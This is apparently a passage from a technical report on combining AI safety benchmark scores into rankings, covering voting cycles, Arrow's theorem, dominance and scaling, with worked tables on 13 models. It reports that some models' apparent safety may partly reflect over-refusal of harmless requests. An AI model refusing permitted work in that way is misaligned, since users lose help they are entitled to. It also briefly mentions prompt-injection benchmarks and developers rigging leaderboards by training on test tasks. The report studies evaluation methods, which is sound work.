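The cause is a cycle: x beats b, b beats a, and a beats x. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. No index can reproduce one, since x would have to score higher than b, b higher than a, and a higher than x. An evaluator who wants an index can instead count how many rivals each model beats by majority, which gives x and a 2 each and b and y 1 each. This count preserves dominance, because a dominating model beats the model it dominates and does at least as well against every third model. Average rank also avoids the problem, with 2 for x, 2.33 for a, 2.67 for b and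 3 for y.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem (1950) covers every rule that combines two or more rankings of three or more models. The table lists the conditions that no such rule can meet all at once, following the version in *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026). For each condition, the table also names a rule that violates it.

| Condition | What it requires | Rule that gives it up |
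|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works for every possible combination of benchmark orders | Pairwise majority, if limited to combinations without cycles |
| Social ordering | The result is a complete ranking with no cycles | Pairwise majority on all combinations |
| Weak Pareto | If A is ahead of B on every benchmark, A ranks above B | Successive majority contests |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of A and B depends only on which of them is ahead on each benchmark | Average rank, mean win rate, number of majority wins |
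| Non-dictatorship | No single benchmark always decides the order of two models that it separates | Ranking by one benchmark and using the others to break ties |

Weak Pareto is a weaker condition than preserving dominance because it applies only when A leads on every measure. A rank-based rule that preserves dominance therefore satisfies weak Pareto and must violate one of the other four conditions.

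Under average rank, adding an inferior model can change the order of the others, as the four-model example shows. Without y, the models x, a and b all have an average rank of 2. Adding y, which ranks directly below x on every benchmark, breaks the tie and puts x first, a second and b third. A slightly worse version of x might rank where y does, so a developer could improve a model's position by entering an inferior copy of it.

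If an evaluator ranks the invented models by jailbreak resistance and breaks ties by refusal and then truthfulness, the order is C, A, B. This rule strictly preserves dominance and allows no compensation, a combination no continuous index can achieve. However, the smallest difference on the first benchmark outweighs any difference on the rest.

Arrow's theorem does not apply to an average of the scores themselves, because it uses more information than the models' rankings on each benchmark. A's mean of 80 and C's mean of 77 stay the same whether or not B is in the table, unless the evaluator rescales the scores by a method such as min-max, which depends on the models present. But Zhang and Hardt point out that averaging assumes points on different benchmarks are comparable.

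### How often cycles and order flips occur

*Beyond Arrow* looked for these problems in results from Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*. The data cover 23 language models, none released after early 2024, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Within each subject, the voters are different measurements, such as accuracy, response time and output length, rather than different benchmarks.

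Gordienko and colleagues found majority cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. In formal logic, for example, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. They also took the 15 most accurate models in each subject, ranked them by average rank on accuracy, time and length, and added one more model. In 44 of the 57 subjects, at least one such addition reversed the order of two of the original models. In high-school world history, adding Llama-2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it worsened Claude 3 Opus's rank on time but not GPT-3.5's.

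Both counts record only whether a problem exists anywhere in a subject, so they don't show how often an evaluator would run into it. A subject counted as cyclic if any three models formed a cycle on any three of six measurements. The same researchers also tested 83 chosen or random sets of three to nine models, using three to six measurements. Pairwise majority gave a consistent ranking 93.65% of the time, while random orders would have done so 66.64% of the time. Consistency fell as more models were compared. With three measurements, it was 98% for three models and 80% for nine.

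The consistent cases are common because real measurements don't produce every possible combination of orders. Gordienko and colleagues study three patterns that rule out cycles:

- The orders are single-peaked if the models can stand in a line such that each measurement has one best point and results get worse in both directions away from it.
- They are group-separable if every set of models splits into two groups, one of which lies entirely above or entirely below the other on each measurement.
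- They are distance-restricted to degree 1 if any two measurements disagree about at most one pair of models.

With an odd number of measurements, each pattern ensures that pairwise majority satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except universal domain. Distance-restricted orders ensure this for even numbers too.

A single peak prevents cycles because a majority cycle among three models requires each to come last on at least one measurement, and the model in the middle of the line never does. Some safety benchmarks might fit this pattern. If the models are ordered by caution, scores on a test of refusing harmful requests could peak at the cautious end, scores on a test of over-refusal at the permissive end, and scores on a test with mixed requests somewhere between. There is no obvious reason why truthfulness scores would also have a single peak along this line.

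The researchers tested 3,486 combinations of models and measurements and counted how often each pattern held in all 57 subjects:

| Pattern | All combinations | Accuracy measurements only | With time or length included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-peaked | 40.9% | 99.0% | 33.1% |
| Group-separable | 34.7% | 88.0% | 27.5% |
| Distance-restricted to degree 1 | 13.2% | 79.3% | 4.3% |

At least one pattern held throughout in 46.5% of combinations. The high figures in the middle column are expected because the four accuracy measurements differ only in how strictly they match a model's answer to the correct one, so combining them is close to counting the same result several times. A safety index usually combines tests of different things, so the last column is probably the better guide.

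An evaluator can still get a usable result when none of the patterns holds. Only four of 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning tasks, fitted a pattern when models were measured on accuracy, training time and prediction time. Pairwise majority nevertheless gave a consistent ranking on 40 datasets, and on another 21 one model beat every other despite cycles among the rest. Gordienko and colleagues advise evaluators to look for such a winner and, if there is none, to report the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it.

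That last step does not always exclude dominated models. In the four-model example, y beats b, so no smaller group beats every model outside it, and the shortlist contains all four models, including the dominated y. Removing dominated models first would fix this and leave x, a and b.

Another response to cycles is to replace the ranking with a maximal lottery. This assigns each model a probability, chosen so that no rival has a positive expected majority margin against a model drawn with those probabilities. In the example, x, a and b get one third each and y gets zero. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the method on people's choices between pairs of model responses in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*. They found that it can favour models that do very badly on particular tasks or for particular groups of users, and they developed a more robust version that yields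 a stable set of top models. The original version would be a poor choice for safety evaluators, who are trying to catch models with even one very bad result.

### How hard each rule is to rig

A developer can raise a model's score on a benchmark by training it on the test questions. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on to bring a given model to the top of a leaderboard. They assumed that training on a task produces a perfect score on it and leaves the other scores unchanged, which favors the developer. The table shows the median number of tasks required, both for all models and for the quarter with the highest mean scores. The MMLU results cover 22 models, and those for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, cover 4,507.

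| Rule | MMLU, all models (of 57) | MMLU, top quarter | BIG-Bench Hard, all models (of 24) | BIG-Bench Hard, top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 | 6.5 | 13 | 9 |
| Median score | 23 | 9.5 | 12 | 10 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 18 | 12 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 21 | 22 | 18 |

Mean win rate was the hardest to rig in every column, again because of compensation. If the leading model scores 60% on a task, rigging a score of 100% puts another model 40 points ahead, and under the arithmetic mean those points make up for losses on other tasks. Under mean win rate, first place is worth the same whatever the margin, so the rigged model has to do well on almost every task. Pairwise majority never requires rigging more than half the tasks, rounded up, because a model that comes first on half of them at worst draws with any rival. The typical model in both suites needed exactly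 that many, 29 of 57 tasks in one and 12 of 24 in the other.

Gordienko and colleagues also proved that finding the minimum set of tasks is NP-hard under the Borda count and mean win rate, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. This offers little practical protection, because they computed the exact minimum for every model in both suites in less than two hours on a laptop.

The columns for the top quarter matter most, because developers near the top have the most to gain from cheating and need the smallest improvement. On MMLU, a typical strong model needed 6.5 subjects under the arithmetic mean and 21 under mean win rate.

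These figures measure resistance to only one kind of manipulation, with the set of models held fixed. They don't cover entering an inferior copy of a model, which can manipulate mean win rate but not the arithmetic mean of unscaled scores. Gordienko and colleagues report that HELM's designers moved away from mean win rate and used the mean score for the HELM Capabilities leaderboard in 2025, because mean win rate depended on which models were compared and was sensitive to small variations in scores. An evaluator who worries more about contaminated training data than about inferior copies has reason to prefer mean win rate, particularly if the evaluator decides which models to include.

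### Diversity against stability

Zhang and Hardt argued in 2024 that a suite of benchmarks cannot be both diverse and stable. They measured diversity by how much the ranking of models varies between tasks, from 0 (the same ranking on every task) to 1 (rankings that look random). To measure instability in eleven suites that use mean win rate, they took the top fifth of the models and searched the rest for those that would most change the order of that top fifth if added.

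More diverse suites were less stable, with a correlation of 0.61 between diversity and the share of pairs that changed order. In more than half of the suites, some model could move by at least half the length of the list. The search looks for the worst case, so ordinary additions would usually change the order less. The researchers also had to estimate some missing scores to calculate diversity.

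The relationship was closer in suites that average scores, with a correlation of 0.96. There, the disturbance replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the differences between models on that task but should leave their order intact, so it affects the ranking in the same way as lowering the task's weight. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose six tasks disagreed strongly (a diversity of 0.82), the worst such disturbance reversed 54% of all pairs of models. On GLUE, a set of nine similar language tasks with a diversity of 0.16, it reversed 11%.

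If no scores are missing, neither disturbance can reverse the order of two models when one dominates the other. Average rank and mean win rate put the dominating model ahead whichever other models are present, and an arithmetic mean does so under any positive weights. Reversals can therefore occur only between models that each beat the other on at least one task, and such pairs become more common as the tasks' rankings differ more.

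## How much of a ranking does dominance settle?

Two dominance-preserving indices can disagree only about pairs in which each model scores higher on at least one measure. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n models, or 78 for 13 models. The choice of weights and formula hardly matters if one model dominates the other in most of these pairs, but it decides almost the whole ranking if that is true of only a few.

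### What chance alone would give

Suppose that no two models tie on any of k components, and that a model's position on one component gives no information about its position on the others. A beats B on any one component with probability 1/2, and on all k with probability (1/2)^k. B beats A on all k equally often, so the pair is comparable with probability

2 × (1/2)^k = 2^(1−k).

If the components rank systems independently and at random, the chance that one of two systems dominates the other is 25% for three components and about 0.4% for nine. Mathematicians call this structure a random k-dimensional partial order, and *Linear Extensions and Comparable Pairs in Partial Orders* (2016) also defines it from k independent random rankings.

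The expected number of non-dominated models follows from a recursion that Jon Bentley and colleagues published in 1978. Call this number N(n, k) for n models and k components. With one component only the top model is non-dominated, so N(n, 1) = 1, and a model on its own is always non-dominated, so N(1, k) = 1. For larger numbers,

N(n, k) = N(n − 1, k) + N(n, k − 1)/n.

This follows from looking at the model that comes last on component k. It can't dominate any other model, so the remaining n − 1 models contribute N(n − 1, k). Every other model beats it on component k, so it is non-dominated only if no model dominates it on the other k − 1 components, which has probability N(n, k − 1)/n.

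For 13 models, the two formulas give:

| Independent components | Chance that a pair is comparable | Expected comparable pairs (of 78) | Expected non-dominated models (of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 78 | 1 |
| 2 | 50% | 39 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 25% | 19.5 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 6.3% | 4.9 | 10.1 |
| 8 | 0.8% | 0.6 | 12.5 |
| 9 | 0.4% | 0.3 | 12.7 |

With nine independent benchmarks, nearly every model would be non-dominated, and the label would be worth very little.

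### Thirteen models on nine safety benchmarks

Real benchmarks are not independent, and a table with no missing scores shows how much difference that makes. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SABER*, introduce a test of how safely AI agents behave when they work on software projects. Before running it, they tried 13 models on nine existing safety benchmarks. XSTest measures over-refusal, by checking whether models comply with harmless requests. The other eight record failures:

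- HarmBench, AgentHarm and NAAMSE measure compliance with harmful instructions, harmful multi-step tasks and jailbreaks.
- PrivacyLens measures leaks of sensitive information, and SafeToolBench measures high-risk use of tools.
- InjecAgent, AgentDyn and Skill-Inject measure how often prompt injection succeeds. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

All the scores are percentages. Higher is better on XSTest and lower is better on the rest.

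| Model | HarmBench | AgentHarm | NAAMSE | PrivacyLens | SafeToolBench | InjecAgent | AgentDyn | Skill-Inject | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.5 | 37.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 4.8 | 15.6 | 30.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20.0 | 53.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 38.1 | 35.5 | 2.6 | 27.7 | 8.4 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 8.1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 43.8 | 37.3 | 4.8 | 14.7 | 14.4 | 62.4 |
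| Qwen3.5-35B | 3.1 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 49.7 | 40.6 | 0.7 | 8.0 | 19.2 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.6 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 67.5 | 46.8 | 14.4 | 12.6 | 23.2 | 59.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22.5 | 11.9 | 26.0 | 54.2 | 37.6 | 11.0 | 38.1 | 43.1 | 63.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.0 | 11.9 | 19.6 | 46.2 | 28.8 | 7.5 | 87.2 | 49.7 | 60.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.9 | 24.4 | 12.4 | 41.8 | 49.5 | 6.5 | 85.0 | 69.7 | 64.0 |
| GLM-5 | 10.6 | 6.2 | 9.2 | 17.9 | 23.8 | 1.5 | 8.6 | 30.7 | 65.6 |
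| GLM-4.7 | 11.6 | 4.0 | 11.8 | 36.1 | 37.2 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 48.5 | 68.2 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 10.9 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 32.5 | 24.4 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 59.5 | 61.8 |
| Ling-flash-2.0 | 11.6 | 4.0 | 35.8 | 76.7 | 46.8 | 7.9 | 1.2 | 62.5 | 65.3 |

The dominance counts below are this report's own calculations from these percentages, not results from the paper. Only 5 of the 78 pairs are comparable. GLM-5 dominates DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-R1; GLM-4.7 dominates DeepSeek-R1; and Qwen3.5-35B dominates the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Nine of the 13 models are non-dominated, and the order of the remaining 73 pairs depends on the index.

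Ling-flash-2.0 is one of the nine, although it has the worst results in the table on both PrivacyLens and NAAMSE. It is undominated because only Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 beat its 1.2% on AgentDyn, and both comply with fewer of the harmless requests.

XSTest has a large effect on the count. Opus 4.6 is best or joint best on six of the eight failure measures, but it is last on XSTest, so it can't dominate any other model. Without XSTest, 19 pairs are comparable and only five models are non-dominated: Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, MiniMax-M2.5, GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5. Opus 4.6 then dominates six models and GPT-5.4 dominates four. An evaluator still shouldn't drop XSTest to get this tidier result, because Hu and colleagues suspect that part of the apparent safety of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 comes from over-refusal, and XSTest is the only one of the nine benchmarks that would reveal it.

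It is also unclear what the XSTest column measures. Hu and colleagues describe it as compliance with harmless requests, but several of its percentages are impossible with XSTest's 250 harmless prompts. All of them are possible with the full set of 450, which includes 200 harmful prompts. If the score counts compliance with any prompt, a perfect model would get about 56%, and a higher score would not always be better. If it counts correct responses to both kinds of prompt, higher is better. The count without XSTest avoids this uncertainty but ignores over-refusal.

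Even without XSTest, Opus 4.6 does not dominate GLM-4.7. It leads on seven of the eight benchmarks, by 47 points on Skill-Inject, but its high-risk rate on SafeToolBench is 37.3% against 37.2%, a difference of one item in 1,000. That rate is the share of items on which a model's risk score exceeds 10 out of 27. Hu and colleagues also publish the average risk score, on which Opus 4.6 does slightly better, at 9.11 against 9.14. Using the average instead would make this pair and one other comparable but three others incomparable, reducing the number of comparable pairs from 19 to 18. With XSTest included, the same five pairs would be comparable with either measure.

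Both counts are far higher than independent benchmarks would produce. The table has 5 comparable pairs on all nine benchmarks, against an expected 0.3 if they were independent, and 19 on the eight without XSTest, against an expected 0.6. The benchmarks rank the models somewhat similarly by safety, which makes dominance more common. The nine benchmarks produce about as many comparable pairs as five independent ones would, and the eight produce about as many as three would. Five and three independent benchmarks would leave an average of 10.1 and 5.8 models non-dominated, fairly close to the actual 9 and 5.

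### Splitting and merging components

The number of comparable pairs also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the results. SafeToolBench covers four kinds of risk, each with one agent and with several, and Hu and colleagues publish average risk scores for all eight parts. If these eight scores replace the single SafeToolBench column, none of the 78 pairs is comparable. For example, DeepSeek-R1 has the highest overall risk score but the lowest for physical injury with one agent, so no model dominates it any longer.

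Economists have found the same effect in rankings of countries. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, counted the comparable pairs in three well-known indices, one of which they examined at three levels of detail:

| Index | Components | Comparable pairs | If components were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Development Index, 2004 | 3 | 69.8% | 25% |
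| Environmental Performance Index, 2008 | 2 | 47.4% | 50% |
| Same index, less merged | 6 | 4.2% | 3.1% |
| Same index, least merged | 10 | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Index of Economic Freedom, 2008 | 10 | 6.5% | 0.2% |

The three versions of the environmental index use the same underlying data and give every country the same overall score. Merging ten components into two raises the share of comparable pairs from 1.5% to 47.4% because averaging removes the disagreements within each group. Foster and colleagues point out that the number of components has no effect by itself. Adding an exact copy of a component changes nothing, and dominance becomes rarer only when the new components disagree with one another.

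Results from a single test can therefore look much more decisive. Hu and colleagues' own benchmark has 716 tasks in three scenarios, which test whether an agent obeys injected instructions, chooses unsafe shortcuts or ignores warnings in the project files. On the rates of harmful violations in these scenarios, 49 of the 78 pairs are comparable, and Opus 4.6 dominates all twelve other models, though it dominated none of them on the nine benchmarks. Adding a fourth component, the share of tasks on which a model failed or refused unnecessarily, reduces the number of comparable pairs to 14, and Opus 4.6 then dominates only three models. Evaluators who report that one model dominates another should say which components they used and how finely they divided them.

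### Dominance and the choice of weights

*PerfArena* (2026), which ranks language models by the speed and resource use of the code they write, justifies using dominance on the grounds that a dominated model is inferior whatever the weights. The converse also holds for weighted sums, so if A outranks B under every set of positive weights, A dominates B.

The difference between the two weighted sums is

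w₁(A₁ − B₁) + w₂(A₂ − B₂) + … + wₙ(Aₙ − Bₙ).

The weighted sum of the differences Aᵢ − Bᵢ is positive whenever A dominates B. If A does not dominate B, either their component scores are identical and they tie, or B leads on some component j. Giving component j nearly all the weight and sharing the rest among the other components brings the sum close to Aⱼ − Bⱼ, which is negative, so B outranks A. An evaluator who claims that the weights don't affect which of two systems ranks higher is therefore claiming that one dominates the other.

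The weights that reverse a pair may be absurd, however, and it helps to know how far an evaluator would have to move from the original ones. Foster and colleagues propose a measure for this. Let L be the higher-ranked model's lead under the original weights, and M the largest margin by which the other model beats it on any single component. The robustness of their order is

r = L / (L + M),

and r = 1 if the other model leads on nothing. Suppose the evaluator keeps a share 1 − ε of the original weighting and lets a critic redistribute the remaining ε. The critic does most damage by putting all of it on the component with the margin M. The lead then becomes (1 − ε)L − εM, which reaches zero when ε = L/(L + M). So r is the largest share of the weight that a critic can redistribute without reversing the order.

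In the invented example from the earlier sections, A leads C by 3 points on the equal-weight average, and C's best margin over A is 26 points, on jailbreaks. The robustness of A's lead is therefore 3/29, or about 10%, and raising the weight on jailbreaks from 33% to just over 40% puts C ahead. C's 1-point lead over B has a robustness of 4%. A's lead over B has a robustness of 100% because A dominates B.

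In a revised version of their paper, Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012) extend the measure from arithmetic to geometric means by first taking the logarithm of each score.

Applying it to the table of 13 models means subtracting each failure rate from 100 and averaging all nine columns equally, with the percentages taken at face value. Opus 4.6 comes first with 87.3 and GPT-5.4 second with 86.8. GPT-5.4's largest lead over Opus 4.6 is 21.4 points, on XSTest, so the order of the top two has a robustness of 2%. Raising the weight on XSTest from 11.1% to 12.9% reverses that order. Even last-placed DeepSeek-R1 overtakes Opus 4.6 once XSTest has slightly more than half the weight.

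Few evaluators would give one benchmark that much weight, so dominance alone understates how much of the ranking is secure. Of the 78 pairs among the 13 models, 51 (65%) keep their order however a quarter of the weight is redistributed. Foster and colleagues found that 92% of country pairs in the 2004 Human Development Index do. But most of the 51 secure pairs include a weak model. Only 7 of the 28 pairs among the eight highest-scoring models keep their order, and none of them includes Opus 4.6, because its XSTest score is low.

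The weights can also change which model comes first, since each of the nine non-dominated models has the highest weighted sum for some choice of positive weights. The next table gives one such choice for each model. Any benchmark left out has a positive weight too small to affect the scores shown.

| Model in first place | Main weights | Score | Runner-up's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Equal on all nine | 87.3 | 86.8 |
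| GPT-5.4 | HarmBench | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| GLM-5 | SafeToolBench | 76.2 | 75.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | XSTest | 68.2 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | XSTest 1/3, AgentHarm 2/3 | 87.4 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | XSTest 2/3, Skill-Inject 1/3 | 70.1 | 68.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | XSTest 1/3, Skill-Inject 2/3 | 80.1 | 77.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | SafeToolBench 1/2, AgentDyn 1/2 | 86.8 | 84.7 |
| Ling-flash-2.0 | XSTest 1/6, AgentDyn 5/6 | 93.2 | 92.6 |

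Some of these weightings would be hard to defend, particularly the one that favours Ling-flash-2.0. But they all preserve dominance, so any objection to them has to be based on what the benchmarks measure and how much each kind of failure matters.

### Non-dominated models that no weighted sum ranks first

It is partly luck that all nine can come first. Suppose three models score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on two components, so that none dominates another. A weighted average with weights w and 1 − w gives them composite scores of w, 1 − w and 0.45. Since w and 1 − w sum to 1, the larger is at least 0.5, so the third model never comes first. If the composite is the minimum of the two components instead, the scores are 0, 0 and 0.45, and the third model comes first.

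*ParetoChat* (2026) calls a non-dominated option *supported* if it comes first under some weighted sum and *unsupported* otherwise. Supported options lie on the outer boundary of the smallest convex shape that contains all the options. The third model is unsupported because it lies inside the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which passes through (0.5, 0.5). If the non-dominated options curve inwards between two extremes, a weighted sum can select only the extremes, and *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) warns against relying on weighted sums when the shape is unknown. Whatever its weights, a safety index that uses a weighted sum may therefore rank a specialist that fails one test completely above a model with moderate scores on every test.

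A defender of weighted sums can reply that the balanced model should not come first, because sending a random half of requests to each specialist would give an expected average of 0.5 on both components, compared with the balanced model's 0.45. More generally, according to *Dominance and potential optimality in multiple criteria decision analysis with imprecise information*, if no permitted weights rank an option first, some mixture of the other options dominates it. This argument works if average performance is what matters and switching between models is practical. It is weaker for safety, because an attacker who can retry a request will soon reach the specialist that complies.

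A weighted minimum can put any non-dominated model first, provided that all its scores are positive and no other model has identical scores. The method is to divide every model's score on each component by the chosen model's score on that component, then rank the models by their lowest ratio. The chosen model's lowest ratio is 1. Every other model's is below 1, because a model that scored at least as high as the chosen one on every component would dominate it. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) describes a similar rule, the weighted Chebyshev rule, which ranks each option by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal.

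This rule can also select options that are only weakly non-dominated, meaning that no other option beats them on every component, though one may beat them on some and tie on the rest. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026), which compares models using people's choices between pairs of responses, deliberately uses this looser standard. A safety evaluator would usually want the stricter one, which also excludes a model that ties with another on some benchmarks and loses to it on the rest.

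With equal weights, ranking the 13 models by their lowest score gives a very different order from ranking them by their average. GLM-5 moves from third place to first because its lowest score is 65.6. Opus 4.6 falls from first to tenth because its lowest score is 32.2, on XSTest.

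## What goes wrong when benchmarks differ in units and direction?

The averages in the previous sections combined only percentages, but safety benchmarks also produce other kinds of numbers. A calibration error is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A judge rating is a grade, often from 1 to 5, that a person or another model gives to a response. An evaluator who averages these with attack success rates has to decide how much of one is worth a given amount of another, and can't work that out from the scores alone.

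### What each type of scale allows

In the 1940s, the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by which changes to their numbers lose no information. *Meaningful, useful and legitimate information in the use of index numbers* (Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs, 2025) calls a statement *meaningful* if these changes don't affect whether it is true. For example, 80 degrees Fahrenheit is twice 40 degrees, but the same temperatures in Celsius are 26.7 and 4.4, so it is meaningless to call one twice as hot as the other.

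| Scale | Permitted changes | Example | Meaningful comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any renumbering that keeps the order | Harm grades from 1 to 5 | Order, medians |
| Interval | A new unit and a new zero | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit | Also differences and means |
| Ratio | A new unit only | Weight in kilograms or pounds | Also ratios |

Judge ratings are usually ordinal. Suppose a judge grades three replies from each of two models for harm, with 5 the worst. Model P gets 3, 3 and 3, and model Q gets 2, 2 and 4. Q's mean is 2.67, so Q looks less harmful. But an evaluator who thinks grades 4 and 5 describe far worse harm could renumber the five grades as 1, 2, 3, 10 and 30. P's mean is still 3, while Q's is now 4.67. The medians (3 for P and 2 for Q) are the same under both numberings, but only because they don't reflect how bad Q's worst reply was.

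Few benchmarks justify their severity scales. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found 36 that distinguish levels of severity. Only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels, such as earlier research or an industry standard.

Some statisticians object to choosing statistics strictly by scale type. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, argue that people who use Stevens's terms this way ignore the early criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. An evaluator may reasonably decide that the steps between grades are equal and average the grades, but this is still the evaluator's choice, and a different choice can reverse the ranking.

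Dominance needs no such decision, because it uses only the order of the models on each component. In *COPA*, a paper on choosing between machine-learning models with several objectives, Javaloy, Vergari and Valera (2025) want every normalisation to be strictly increasing, so that the same models remain non-dominated. Such a normalisation protects dominance only if the component scores are meaningful. For example, if the mean harm grade is a component and P and Q tie on everything else, which model dominates depends on which of the two numberings is used for the grades.

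### Who sets the exchange rate?

Ebert and Welsch (2004), in *Meaningful environmental indices*, studied which indices give the same ranking whatever units the components are in. Welsch, in *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*, uses Dutch pollution figures to show how a change of units can reverse a result. Between 1980 and 1985, sulphur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare, while phosphorus rose from 306 to 310 kilotons. The average of the two fell from 258 to 255, which suggests that pollution fell. If phosphorus is measured in units a tenth the size, it rises from 3,060 to 3,100 and the average rises from 1,635 to 1,650, which suggests that pollution rose.

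AI safety scores can behave the same way. Suppose attacks on model E succeed 30% of the time and its calibration error is 0.08, while F's figures are 32% and 0.05. With both measures written as fractions, the average failure is 0.190 for E and 0.185 for F, so F scores better. If someone enters the attack success rate as a percentage, the averages are 15.04 and 16.03, and E scores better.

The geometric mean avoids this because a change of unit multiplies every model's score by the same factor. It puts F ahead in both cases, 0.126 to 0.155 and 1.26 to 1.55. The next table lists the general results Welsch reports for continuous indices that strictly preserve dominance.

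| What evaluators may change | Indices whose ranking stays the same |
|---|---|
| Each component's unit and zero, separately | None |
| Each component's zero separately, but one unit for all | Weighted sums |
| Each component's unit separately, but no zeros | Weighted geometric means, on positive scores |
| One unit for all, and no zeros | Power means, among others |

If evaluators may change every aspect of each component's scale independently, a continuous index can keep its ranking only by depending on a single component, and then it preserves dominance only weakly. The same is true of an index that combines an interval-scale component with a ratio-scale one, as some water-quality indices do with temperature and pollutant loads.

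Most safety benchmarks report percentages, which have a fixed zero and a fixed maximum, so careful evaluators can agree on the units. They still have to agree on how much a point on each benchmark should count. Javaloy and colleagues give the example of accuracy and the area under the ROC curve, which both measure a classifier on a scale from 0 to 1 but are not immediately comparable.

Early air-pollution research shows how much the choice of scale can affect a composite score. Roberts and colleagues describe an index that added up the weights of all pollutants, which is a meaningful sum. By this measure, carbon monoxide made up more than half of American air pollution. But the health standards of the time allowed 7,800 units of carbon monoxide and 330 of nitrogen dioxide. When researchers divided each pollutant by its allowed level, carbon monoxide's share fell to just over 2%.

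Those researchers could base their exchange rates on evidence about health, however rough. AI safety has no comparable table showing how many points of calibration error do as much damage as one point of attack success. Yu and colleagues point out that even on one benchmark, halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm. They also found that 79% of benchmarks rely mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates, which measure how often a model fails but not how badly.

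### How a third model can reorder two others

Min-max scaling sets exchange rates between components even when the evaluator doesn't choose them, and those rates depend on which models are in the table. For example, suppose an evaluator ranks three new models with scores from 0 to 1 on two components, then adds a fourth model, D.

| Model | Raw scores | Scaled average without D | Scaled average with D |
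|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.80, 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| C | 0.70, 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| D | 0.10, 0.45 | – | 0.14 |

Without D, scores on the first component span 0.20, from C's 0.70 to A's 0.90. A's lead of 0.10 over B is half of that span. On the second component, B's lead of 0.08 is 44% of a span of 0.18, so A ranks above B. Adding D widens the first span to 0.80 and leaves the second unchanged. A's lead is then an eighth of the first span, so B ranks above A.

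A new model doesn't have to score as badly as D to put B ahead. Any model that scores below 0.675 on the first component and between 0.40 and 0.58 on the second will do so. If the evaluator instead removes C and D because A and B dominate them, A scales to (1, 0) and B to (0, 1), so they tie. The raw averages are 0.70 for A and 0.69 for B in every case.

A weighted sum of min-max scaled scores still preserves dominance, because dividing by the span never makes a component's weight zero or negative. A therefore stays ahead of C and D no matter what else the evaluator adds to the comparison.

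Welsch notes that standardising scores by their mean and standard deviation has the same weakness, because both change with new observations. Evaluators can prevent this by fixing the bounds in advance, though he adds that the choice of bounds is always somewhat arbitrary. With a fixed scale, readers can at least see that choice, and a model whose results stay the same will get the same score next year.

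The choice of scaling can greatly change which model is selected. Javaloy and colleagues searched 2,148 language models from a public leaderboard for one that balanced average performance against carbon emissions, giving each equal importance. A plain weighted sum gave a model in the top 1% for performance but only the top 87% for emissions. Dividing each measure by its maximum before taking the weighted sum gave a model based on GPT-2, which was in the top 0.05% for emissions but only the top 91% for performance. Their own method, which replaces each value with its rank among the models, gave one in the top 18% on both. Like other rank-based indices, however, it depends on which models are included.

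### Two published composites

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tests 18 models for dangers such as cyberattacks and deception, and gives each model a capability score for comparison. To calculate the score, it min-max scales every benchmark across the tested models, then gives half the weight to general benchmarks and half to benchmarks for the particular risk. If a risk has no specialised benchmarks, the score is the average over the general ones.

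The raw results on 11 general benchmarks show the same problem as the invented example. Llama-3.3-70B beats Llama-3.1-405B on the scaled average by 0.473 to 0.472, but if Llama-3.1-8B is removed from the table, the 405B model wins by 0.401 to 0.398. Both larger models dominate the 8B model, but it was alone in last place on eight of the 11 benchmarks and so set the bottom of their scales. These margins are too small to justify choosing one of the larger models over the other, but readers couldn't see that from a table showing only the ranks.

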